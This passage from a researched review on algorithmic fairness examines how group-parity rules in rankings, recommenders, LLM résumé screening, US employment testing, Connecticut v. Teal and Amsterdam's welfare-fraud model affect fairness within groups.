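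With both quotas, each page must contain either a white man and a Black woman or a white woman and a Black man. Alan and Ella have the highest combined score (176), followed by Carol and David (172). This puts Ella ahead of Carol, a higher-scoring woman, and David, a higher-scoring Black candidate. Ben has the second-highest individual score but is on the last page, behind Carol, a lower-scoring white candidate, and David, a lower-scoring man. Candidates are therefore out of score order among men, women, white candidates and Black candidates.

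No list that meets both quotas can avoid this. Carol and David have to share a page, and each white man has to share one with a Black woman. If a white man's page comes before Carol and David's, the Black woman on it is ahead of both of them despite her lower score. If it comes after theirs, he is behind two people with lower scores.

People who share both race and gender are still ranked in order. Alan is ahead of Ben, and Ella is ahead of Fay, because swapping two Black women would not affect either quota. So whether anyone has lost to a weaker member of their own group depends on whether Carol and Ella count as members of the same group.

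### Diversity quotas and in-group fairness

*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) studies this effect with a larger example and two real datasets. In the example, twelve people apply for four places on a committee, which must have two men, two women and at least one white, one Black and one Asian member. The committee with the highest total score (373) consists of two white men, a Black woman with a score of 90 and an Asian woman with 86. It leaves out two white women with scores of 96 and 95. Another committee, scoring 372, includes the top-scoring woman and a top-scoring Black candidate. It still passes over some stronger candidates, including a man with a score of 98, but it spreads the loss over more groups.

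Yang and colleagues call a selection in-group fair if it keeps the within-group order intact. They measure departures from this in two ways, and in both cases 1 means no departure:

- IGF-Ratio divides the lowest accepted score in a group by the highest rejected score. For women in the committee with the highest total, this is 86/96, or 0.90.
- IGF-Aggregated takes each accepted member in turn and adds up the scores of everyone in the group who is at least as strong. It calculates what share of that total belongs to accepted members, and reports the lowest share. For the woman with 90, the share is 90/(96 + 95 + 90), or 0.32, which is the lowest for the women on this committee.

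The ratio depends on how much weaker the accepted person is, while the aggregated measure also depends on how many stronger people the selection skipped. That is why the same committee looks nearly fair to women on one measure and very unfair on the other.

One of the real datasets covers 5,110 people in a US survey of medical spending, scored by how many times they needed medical care. Yang and colleagues made lists of 20 to 100 people, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups at every point in the list. On both measures, some groups were below 0.1 while others were very high. Young people and American Indians did worst. Both groups had low scores, and a young American Indian counts towards two quotas but takes up only one place. This frees a place for a high scorer from another group, so the list with the highest total score skips higher-scoring young people and higher-scoring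 American Indians. A ranking of 51 computer science departments by number of publications had the same problem, with small departments and those in two southern regions doing worst.

To spread the loss more evenly, Yang and colleagues add a minimum level of in-group fairness for every group. They search for the highest minimum that all groups can reach together, fix that level for the group that prevents it from rising further, and repeat the process with the remaining groups until every group has its level. In the medical data, the quotas alone reduced the total score by 28% to 34%, depending on the length of the list, and adding the minimums reduced it by another 1% to 7%. After the minimums were added, White people did considerably worse on the aggregated measure, especially in longer lists, while American Indians did much better.

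These experiments compare lists with and without quotas, so they show that quotas cause the loss. They are weaker evidence of how much the loss matters to people, because needing more medical care is not a qualification and a list of departments does not decide who gets a job. The low values are also for broad groups such as "young people". As with Ella and Fay, choosing a lower-scoring young American Indian over a higher-scoring one does not help to maximise a list's total score under these quotas.

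### What a lottery over rankings buys

Even when a quota preserves the order within each group, its burden may fall on a few people. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women. Ranked by score, the men take places 1, 2, 4 and 5. If women must make up about half of the top k places for every k, the best places the men can get are 1, 2, 5 and 7. The two highest-scoring men keep their places, the third drops one place and the fourth drops two.

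García-Soriano and Bonchi instead draw the ranking at random from several that all meet the quota. They choose the probabilities to minimize the largest expected loss to any person, then the next largest, and so on. Their algorithm builds the lottery by repeatedly giving more weight to the people doing worst, finding the best valid ranking for those weights and adding that ranking to the lottery. In the example, the men have to give up three places between them, so the lottery can reduce the largest expected loss from two places to three-quarters of a place.

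The lottery method was tested on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and 1,000 highest-scoring women in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, where only four women were in the top 100. With a quota of roughly 30% women at every point in the list, the worst-off person lost 358 places in the best fixed ranking. Under the lottery, nobody had an expected loss of more than about 186 places. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by less than 1%. Among the top 1,000 scorers in a set of US law school admissions data, the lottery reduced the largest expected loss from 10 places to about 5.5.

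García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that the lottery satisfies "intra-group meritocracy", which means that a stronger member of a group does at least as well as a weaker one on average. A single draw can still put the weaker one first. In their example, all four possible rankings place some man above a man with a higher score, and the weakest man comes first in about one draw in five. Some draws also move a man down three places, which is more than anybody loses in the fixed ranking.

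The lottery gives up the order within a group to distribute expected losses more evenly. This makes most sense for a recruiting website that runs the same search many times, because people's actual positions then average out. In a one-off decision such as university admission, only the chances are more even. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing the probabilities and holding the draw in public.

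Gorantla and colleagues use lotteries for a different reason. A fixed ranking, like a sharp cut-off, separates people with almost identical scores, even if the difference is only an estimation error. Their method guarantees each person a minimum chance of appearing in each part of the list, and every list it draws meets the group quotas. Earlier lotteries often met the quotas only on average, so the number of people from a group in the top ten could easily be off by about three. In the experiments, the new method reduced the total value of the rankings by at most 6% compared with existing methods.

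### Popular and unpopular products

Recommender systems suggest products, films or songs to users, and parity here often means giving groups of items equal exposure. Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo (2023), in *Fairness for All*, tested an existing method that reorders recommendations to narrow the gap between popular items (the top 20%) and the rest. They measured how much exposure the least popular items received within each group.

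In one test on Amazon beauty products, the method roughly halved the gap between the groups, from 46 to 23 on the researchers' scale. But the exposure score for the least popular items within the groups fell from 0.74 to 0.29. It fell by more than half for all five recommendation models on both datasets for which Pellegrini and colleagues give detailed results. They suspect this is partly because the line between popular and unpopular items is fixed. A system can satisfy the rule by recommending items just below the line, which leaves the most obscure ones with less exposure than before.

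Their repair gives obscure items a bonus in the reordering. In the same test, a small bonus reduced the gap between groups to 6 and raised the exposure score to 0.42, with almost the same accuracy as the original recommendations. A large bonus raised the exposure score to 0.88, but accuracy was 42% lower than without reordering.

This is direct evidence that a parity method can make benefits more unequal inside both groups, and that a better method can achieve more parity with less of this harm. It does not show that the method broke the within-group order, since an obscure product is not necessarily a better match for the user than a popular one. Products also have no interests, although the people who make and sell them do.

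### Unequal recommendations within groups of users

Recommendations can also be better for some users than for others. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured this for recommenders built on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The models saw what users had watched, applied for or listened to in the past, and suggested ten new films, jobs or musicians. The researchers grouped users by three attributes at a time:

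- gender, age and whether they worked, for films
- degree, years of experience and field of study, for jobs
- gender, age and continent, for music

They scored each user's recommendations by how many were correct and how high the correct ones were on the list. They applied the same inequality measures to groups' average scores and to individuals' scores. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same score, for GLM-4-9B, one of the best of the four models.

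| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tested | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Groups formed by the three attributes | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Inequality between groups | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Inequality between individuals | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Users with no correct recommendation | 62% | 95% | 34% |

Rampisela and colleagues also split the inequality for this model into inequality between groups and inequality within groups. Inequality within groups was always larger, and was nearly as large as inequality between individuals, whichever attributes they used. Giving the models users' attributes generally made little difference.

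Much of the inequality between individuals comes from users who received no correct recommendations. If 62% of users score zero, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.62, however evenly the model serves everyone else. Group averages hide these differences between users, much as they do in inequality indices for yes-or-no decisions.

The experiment shows that similar group averages can hide large differences between users. It does not show that parity causes those differences, because none of the recommenders had to satisfy a parity rule. Rampisela and colleagues leave the effects of such rules to future work.

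Like the parity criteria for yes-or-no decisions, some measures of group fairness in rankings do not depend on the order within a group. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) proves that two such measures, DTD and DTR, stay the same when two members of one group swap places. Two related measures that use expected clicks, DID and DIR, respond to such swaps.

### Language models that screen résumés

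Employers increasingly use language models to sort job applications. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job posting. When the researchers changed the name on a top-five résumé to suggest a different race or gender, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average.

Changing the name on a résumé to another from the same group, such as from one white woman's name to another's, had a very similar effect to changing it to a name from a different group, so the effect of changing groups is not by itself strong evidence of discrimination. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top-five résumés out of the top five for one model. Equally qualified members of the same group can therefore get different results for no good reason. The models also favoured different groups,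 with white women most often the top group for one model and white men for another.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models can identify the better of two candidates. They generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other, and let the model decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in about 90% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in fewer than half. For most models, almost all errors were cases where the model declined to choose. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99% of the time. Newer models are now available.

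The researchers also paired equally qualified candidates and had the models choose one. Several models chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have overcorrected some models, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after such training. In their main results, they also do not report separately how often a model chose the weaker of two candidates of the same race and gender.

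No study appears to have applied a fairness method to a language model used in hiring and then reported the effects both between and within groups. Castleman and colleagues' résumé pairs would suit such a test. Researchers could give both candidates in a pair the same race and gender, and check whether a model picks the better candidate less often after training or instructions meant to equalize selection rates.

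## Evidence from employment tests, court cases and a welfare system

The experiments could run the same people through two models and compare the results. An employer or a city usually decides each case once, so nobody can say for certain whom it would have chosen under a different rule. Still, the US Employment Service, the state of Connecticut and the city of Amsterdam each left a record detailed enough to show how a parity rule worked and whom it left out.

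### Test scores converted within racial groups

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, ranked applicants by their General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) percentiles within three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. Staff combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. They converted each score to a percentile by comparing it with the scores of workers from the same group who had taken the test in earlier studies. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups. Offices referred people in order of percentile, so these two applicants were tied.

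The figures come from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report in which a National Research Council committee evaluated the system. In the committee's example, ten people apply for two jobs and the employer asks to see four of them.

| Applicant | Percentile among all test-takers | Score after conversion | Referred without conversion | Referred with conversion |
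|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 71 | 71 | yes | yes |
| 2, white | 65 | 65 | yes | no |
| 3, white | 63 | 63 | yes | no |
| 4, Black | 60 | 82 | yes | yes |
| 5, white | 58 | 58 | no | no |
| 6, white | 57 | 57 | no | no |
| 7, white | 54 | 54 | no | no |
| 8, Black | 51 | 73 | no | yes |
| 9, Black | 48 | 70 | no | yes |
| 10, Black | 38 | 60 | no | no |

The conversion puts Black applicants with raw scores of 51 and 48 ahead of white applicants with 65 and 63. Within each group, though, a higher raw score never leads to a lower percentile. The office refers the top three of the four Black applicants and the top one of the six white applicants, so nobody loses to a lower-scoring member of their own group. The conversion has the same effect as group-specific thresholds, which are also the most accurate way to select a given share of each group. This follows from how percentiles work, so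 no controlled comparison is needed to establish it.

The older system disturbed the order within groups much more. Offices had referred people at random from everyone above a minimum score, so a strong applicant could lose to a much weaker one of the same race. The committee estimated that ranking by raw score would have a correlation of 0.22 with job performance, ranking by converted score 0.20, and random referral above a minimum 0.13 at best. If offices referred 20% of majority applicants, they would refer 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 20% using converted scores. The Employment Service therefore moved towards both parity and a stricter order within groups, although ranking by raw score would also have produced the stricter order.

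The conversion preserves the order of test scores within each group, but those scores are only a rough guide to who would do the job well. The committee put the average correlation between GATB scores and supervisors' ratings at 0.3. At that correlation, if scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants from the same group would be the better worker only about 60% of the time.

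The committee defended the conversion mainly because of this weakness in the test. When a test predicts poorly and one group has a lower average score, a larger share of that group's good workers fall below the cut-off. In a study of 136 carpenters, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters with good ratings had failed the test. A lower cut-off for Black carpenters would have brought these rates closer together, as equal opportunity requires. But among those who passed, 87% of the white carpenters and 62% of the Black carpenters had good ratings, and a lower cut-off for Black carpenters would probably have widened this gap in precision.

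The committee recommended that the Employment Service continue to adjust scores, but it objected to the way the Service reported them. Employers saw a percentile without the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment, so they could easily assume that two people with the same percentile had done equally well on the test. Applicants did not learn that the Service compared them only with their own group, which the committee called "deceptive". The committee also proposed referring everyone who qualified on either the adjusted or the unadjusted score. In the example, the employer would then see six people instead of four, and no white applicant would lose a referral because of the adjustment.

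The evidence is limited because the referral rates are estimates, calculated without following real applicants. When the committee applied the conversion to existing workers in 72 jobs and set the cut-off to accept half of the nonminority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%, so parity was only approximate. The committee's analysis also stops at referral, and an employer who saw three Black applicants could still hire the weakest of them.

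A licensing test for insurance agents in Illinois shows what can happen when an institution changes the test instead of the scores. The Golden Rule Insurance Company had sued on behalf of five Black candidates who failed the test in 1976. Under the settlement, test designers had to prefer questions that at least 40% of candidates answered correctly and on which the success rates of Black and white candidates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The gap in scores shrank only modestly. The National Academies committee warned that this procedure tends to remove the questions most closely related to a candidate's total score, which makes the test less accurate for both groups. A less accurate test puts more people in the wrong order within each group, a harm that the conversion avoided. However, the committee's warning was a prediction about test quality and did not include a measurement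 of how much the order changed.

Two years later, Congress banned the conversion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The main objection to the conversion had been that applicants could lose to a lower-scoring member of another group, and the ban protects them from this. But it also rules out the method that best preserves the order within groups. An employer who still wants more equal hiring rates may look for a different test or change the weights of a test's parts, and either change can reorder the members of every group. Lipton and colleagues' model that favoured applicants with long hair is an extreme example of this problem.

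### Connecticut v. Teal

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerns people who lost out even though their group did well overall. Four Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had been provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the position they had to pass a written test, and all four failed. They sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and had nothing to do with the job. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed.

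| | Took the test | Passed | Promoted | Promoted, as a share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 48 | 26 (54.2%) | 11 (22.9%) | 42% |
| White candidates | 259 | 206 (79.5%) | 35 (13.5%) | 17% |

Black candidates passed at 68% of the rate of white candidates, which fails the four-fifths rule. However, they were promoted at about 170% of the white rate. The appeals court described the second stage as an affirmative-action program, although Connecticut disputed this. The state argued that the final result, which lawyers call the "bottom line", favoured Black candidates and was therefore a complete defence. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four.

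Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, prohibits classifying employees in ways that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, took this to protect each person's chance to compete, so a fair share of promotions for the group was not enough. Candidates had to pass the test to go further, and the state had to show that it measured skills the job required. The four Black employees who had failed the test still had a complaint, even though the state had treated other Black employees generously.

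Brennan cited an earlier case, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*, about an employer that refused to hire women with preschool children. Women held 75% to 80% of the positions, but the Court still found that such a rule violated the law unless the job genuinely required it. The rule excluded a subgroup of women, as in Kearns and colleagues' example of the bank that refuses every Black woman. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Teal*, a justice asked whether Connecticut would rely on the bottom line even if Black candidates had needed a score of 75 and white candidates only 65.

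It is less clear that *Teal* involved a broken order within the group. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test had no chance of promotion. Whether any of them was stronger than the 11 whom the state promoted depends on whether the test measured anything useful. The Court did not decide this and sent the case back. If the test was irrelevant to the job, it in effect eliminated candidates at random before the real selection.

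The promotions did not cause this harm either. The test had excluded the 22 before the state chose whom to promote, and it would have excluded them even if the state had then ignored race. If the defence had succeeded, parity would have become a cause, because employers could have kept a bad test and compensated by promoting more of the minority candidates who passed.

Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by three others. A claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, relies on group statistics. The four plaintiffs had used their group's pass rate to prove their case, so Powell thought the state should be able to answer with the group's promotion rate. He agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but he accused the majority of confusing disparate impact claims with claims of intentional discrimination, which an individual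 can also bring.

Powell had a point, because the four employees would have had no disparate impact claim if Black and white candidates had failed the test at the same rate, however arbitrary the test was. The ruling protects individuals from a bad test only if the test also produces a gap between groups. It does not help someone who loses a promotion to a weaker colleague of the same race through a process that treats the races alike.

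He also expected employers to react in ways that would leave minority candidates worse off. They could adopt simple quotas, or combine the test with other factors in one overall decision, so that only the final rates would matter. Connecticut could then have satisfied the four-fifths rule by promoting six Black and 40 white candidates, five fewer Black supervisors than it appointed. The four plaintiffs might still have preferred a combined decision, because their two years in the job could have made up for a low test score.

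### US law after Teal

The Supreme Court returned to the wording about individuals in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion and later demoted her, giving both positions to gay colleagues. The lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement and held that the same standard applies to everyone.

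*Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, so it did not change the rule about tests in *Teal*. The ruling makes it easier to complain of unfairness between groups, as when a white applicant claims to have lost a job because of race. It does little for an applicant who loses to a weaker candidate from their own group.

An executive order from 2025 led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate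 impact rule* (2026).

The Justice Department's opinion does not bind Congress or the courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Claims under state law also remain, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In late 2026, a candidate who fails an irrelevant test that excludes more Black than white people can therefore still rely on *Teal*, but is unlikely to get help from the federal government.

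By October 2026 the EEOC had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Under them, federal agencies had usually left an employer alone if its final results showed no adverse impact. Individuals could still sue over a single test, and the Court refused to let employers use their final results as a defence.

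Public data on groups may shrink too. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a reporting requirement that dates from 1966. It requires companies with at least 100 employees to count their workers by sex, race and type of job each year. These counts can show that few women hold senior positions, but they have never shown which women an employer passed over in favour of others.

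### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications the city should investigate. An investigation can involve a demand for bank statements or an unannounced home visit, so being wrongly flagged is harmful. The city disclosed the model, its code and aggregate results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published its findings with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The story is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

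The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It did not use sex, nationality or age. Any applicant with a risk score above 0.56 was to be investigated.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who did nothing that warranted an investigation. In a first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Its precision was nevertheless higher for non-Dutch applicants, with 33% of their flags wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were still wrongly flagged more often because the model flagged 53% of them and only 35% of Dutch applicants.

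To narrow the gap in wrongful flags, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 investigations of people with non-Western nationalities found a problem, compared with 40 of 100 for people with Western nationalities. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 5/6 of a case and each one without a problem as 5/4, the totals become 50 and 50. Swapping the weights for Western cases also gives 50 and 50. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

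In tests, the reweighting almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. A live pilot followed from June to August 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The table lists which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

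| | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | women | Dutch |
| First model | men, by 14% | non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted model in tests | men | almost equal |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | women, by 22% | Dutch |

In the pilot, the model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better at finding applications with problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm.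 The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals.

The reversal in the pilot is weak evidence about reweighting, because the applicants and the investigations were also new. The new bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias, so it may have come from who applied that summer or from how investigators judged the cases. The pilot was also small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a difference of 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The two published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers continued to screen the same applications during the pilot.

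The result for parents is more informative. The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the gap was larger after the reweighting. Both versions of the model appear to have been tested on the same applications, so new applicants would not explain the change. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs unavoidable and says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another when groups differ in how often they make errors. This claim is stronger than the theorems by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova support, since under those theorems a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Nor do they imply that a fairer result for migrants must be less fair to parents.

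In Amsterdam, the documented harm moved from some groups to others. The gap between parents and non-parents widened, but this is also a gap between groups, so it does not show that anyone did worse relative to similar members of their own group. It does raise that possibility, because some migrants are parents, and they may have gained less from the reweighting than other migrants or even been harmed by it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model could become fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

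The published results are not enough to determine whether he was right. They cover sex, three age limits, two measures of citizenship and two definitions of parenthood, but only one trait at a time. They also don't show whether the reweighting changed how people within a group ranked by risk. It could have, because the model had no data on nationality, so reweighting could make it more lenient towards migrants only by changing how the 15 facts affected everybody's score.

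Amsterdam disclosed far more than most institutions. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but these audits compare rates between groups, including groups defined by both sex and race, and do not cover how the tools rank people within a group. Nobody appears to have counted how many audits of deployed systems report effects within groups, and none of the audits described here reports them.

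Privacy law only partly explains the missing results. Amsterdam could not share individual records with the reporters, so it ran their tests itself and sent back the totals. It could have calculated results for migrant women in the same way, or measured how well the model ranked migrants against each other before and after the reweighting.

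## Whether the two aims conflict in principle, and what people judge fair

Even a complete audit of Amsterdam's model would not have settled how much harm to some migrants the city should accept in order to treat migrants fairly on average. That is a moral question, and researchers disagree about whether group and individual fairness really conflict. Benítez-Peña and colleagues hold that an institution has to trade off group parity and individual fairness. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict rests on a misconception. Both arguments mostly concern pairs from different groups, such as a man who loses an interview to a woman with similar qualifications, so they need some adapting before they apply to two members of the same group.

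### Binns on the principles behind both aims

Binns looks for a moral principle behind each aim. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's idea that similar cases should be treated alike. Group parity seems to rest on egalitarianism. One version of egalitarianism is luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose.

Binns argues that consistency and egalitarianism do not compete. Consistency requires treating like cases alike, but it does not determine which cases are alike. A man and a woman with the same record count as similar only if we leave their sex out of the comparison, and consistency alone gives no reason to leave it out. Egalitarianism can provide that reason, and it can guide the design of a similarity metric as easily as that of a parity rule.

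On this account, what is fair depends on why the groups differ. Suppose a college finds that group A has lower average scores than group B on the SAT, a US admissions test. If the college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of A's applicants by 100 points on average, it can require equal admission rates or adopt a metric that counts a 1500 from A as equal to a 1600 from B. If it concludes that the gap comes from the applicants' own choices, it can compare raw scores or require only that its predictions are equally well calibrated in both groups.

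| Assumed cause of the gap | Matching individual measure | Matching group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

The two measures in each row reflect the same view, so conflicts appear only between measures from different rows. The raw metric conflicts with statistical parity, and the adjusted metric, which Dwork and colleagues had already suggested, likewise conflicts with equal calibration.

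Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, so it generalizes from earlier cases whichever measure it satisfies. Someone who thinks a college should judge each applicant entirely on their own circumstances has reason to object to both measures, and perhaps to using a model at all.

The measures in each row of the table match less closely than the table suggests, especially for people in the same group. A calibrated score can be very coarse. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same average score, so it cannot favour the strongest applicants there. This counts against Binns's view that an equally calibrated model is unlikely to pass over a better-qualified applicant for a worse one.

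### When people agree on the causes but places are scarce

Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, also regard the two aims as complementary. In their example, applicants 1, 2 and 3 belong to one group and applicants 4, 5 and 6 to another. Everyone accepts that group membership is irrelevant to getting a loan and that a certain attribute, which applicants 2, 3, 5 and 6 have, is essential.

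If the bank lends to applicants 1, 2, 5 and 6, two-thirds of each group get loans, but applicant 1 gets one without having the essential attribute, while applicant 3, who has it and belongs to the same group, does not. If the bank lends to 2, 3, 5 and 6 instead, the rates are the same and nobody is passed over in this way, so the conflict in this example is only apparent.

Now suppose the bank can make only two loans. It can keep parity by lending to one person in each group, but it then has to choose between applicants 2 and 3, who are equally qualified, and between 5 and 6. A lottery would give all four the same chance, but two of them would still go without a loan. Parity does not cause this problem, because a bank with no parity rule would also have to turn away two of the four. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove a general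 version. Like a sharp cut-off, any rule that can only answer yes or no separates some people who are almost alike, unless it gives everyone the same answer. (The proof takes for granted that there are people close to the line.)

Agreeing on the causes also helps less when an injustice has affected some members of a group more than others. Suppose everyone accepts that adversity lowered group A's scores by 100 points on average, but it lowered Omar's by 200 and didn't affect Nina's. The college has two places for four applicants.

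| Applicant | Group | SAT score | Score without adversity | Score with 100 points added for group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | A | 1480 | 1480 | 1580 |
| Omar | A | 1400 | 1600 | 1500 |
| Paul | B | 1590 | 1590 | 1590 |
| Rita | B | 1490 | 1490 | 1490 |

If the college adds 100 points for everyone in A, it admits Paul and Nina. This follows the adjusted scores and admits half of each group, which satisfies both measures in the second row of Binns's table. But Omar, who would have had the highest score without the adversity, loses his place to Nina, a weaker member of his own group. A college that knew each applicant's history could admit Omar and Paul and still have parity. The two aims are compatible here, but adjusting scores by the group's average is unfair to Omar because it ignores differences in adversity within the group.

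The case is harder when adversity has reduced people's abilities instead of just hiding them. Suppose one place is left, and an applicant from B has an 80% chance of graduating. An applicant from A has a 60% chance, but would have had 80% with a decent school, and everyone agrees that the bad school was an injustice. Binns writes that rejected members of B cannot complain of unfairness based on their higher raw scores unless they dispute the assumption that the groups are really equal. But the applicant from B can accept that assumption and still ask why they should lose the place because of an injustice they did not cause. Losing it would be a matter of luck for them too. Once everyone agrees on the causes, the remaining dispute is about how far decision-makers are responsible for correcting existing inequalities, which Binns recognizes is a separate and politically difficult question.

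### Whether measured features reflect real merit

Friedler and colleagues trace the disagreement to a gap between the qualities an institution cares about and the features it can measure. A college may want applicants with grit, for example, but it only has their answers to a survey about grit. The real qualities make up what the authors call the construct space, and the measurements make up the observed space. Since nobody can see the construct space, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Two are common:

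- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements preserve the real differences between people almost exactly.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of the real qualities, so a larger gap in the measurements comes from bias. Some people hold instead that the groups do differ, but that an institution should act as if they did not.

If people's records accurately reflect their real qualities, an institution that gives similar decisions to people with similar records also treats people with similar real qualities similarly. If the groups are equal in those qualities, parity ensures that the whole process does not discriminate between them. If they are not equal, parity discriminates against the group that really performs better, because its members get worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group.

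The choice is partly moral. A college might want to reward what applicants have already achieved, reward their potential at birth, or reduce social inequality. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who suggests that people disagree about when in life opportunities should be made equal. Someone who thinks applicants should be held responsible for their own efforts by the time they apply will be more willing to accept the scores as they are than someone who thinks admission is the time to equalize opportunities.

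If the measurements are accurate, each group's ranking is correct, and an institution cannot defend departing from it as a correction of bias. The assumption that the groups are equal, by contrast, implies nothing about how two members of the same group compare. Omar and Nina's group may be as able as Paul and Rita's, but Omar could still be more or less able than Nina. Assuming that groups are equal therefore supports parity between them, but not any particular change to the order within a group.

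The measure of discrimination that Friedler and colleagues propose also fails to detect a broken order. They call it group skew:

group skew = distortion between groups / distortion within groups.

Distortion is how much distances change from the real qualities to the decisions. The distortion within a group depends on the overall pattern of distances, not on who is where, so the skew would stay the same if a college swapped the outcomes of group A's strongest and weakest members. More distortion within groups even lowers the skew. If the distortion between groups is 0.2, the skew falls from 2 to 0.5 when the distortion within groups rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

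*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes the model, emphasizing that its definitions of structural bias and non-discrimination both refer to a space that nobody can know. Binns adds that both assumptions may be false. For example, members of a disadvantaged group might be more able than everyone else once we account for the obstacles they had to overcome.

### Fleisher's case against individual fairness as a definition

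If the choice of metric already involves a moral judgement, individual fairness may not explain what fairness is. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness, although it can still be a useful tool.

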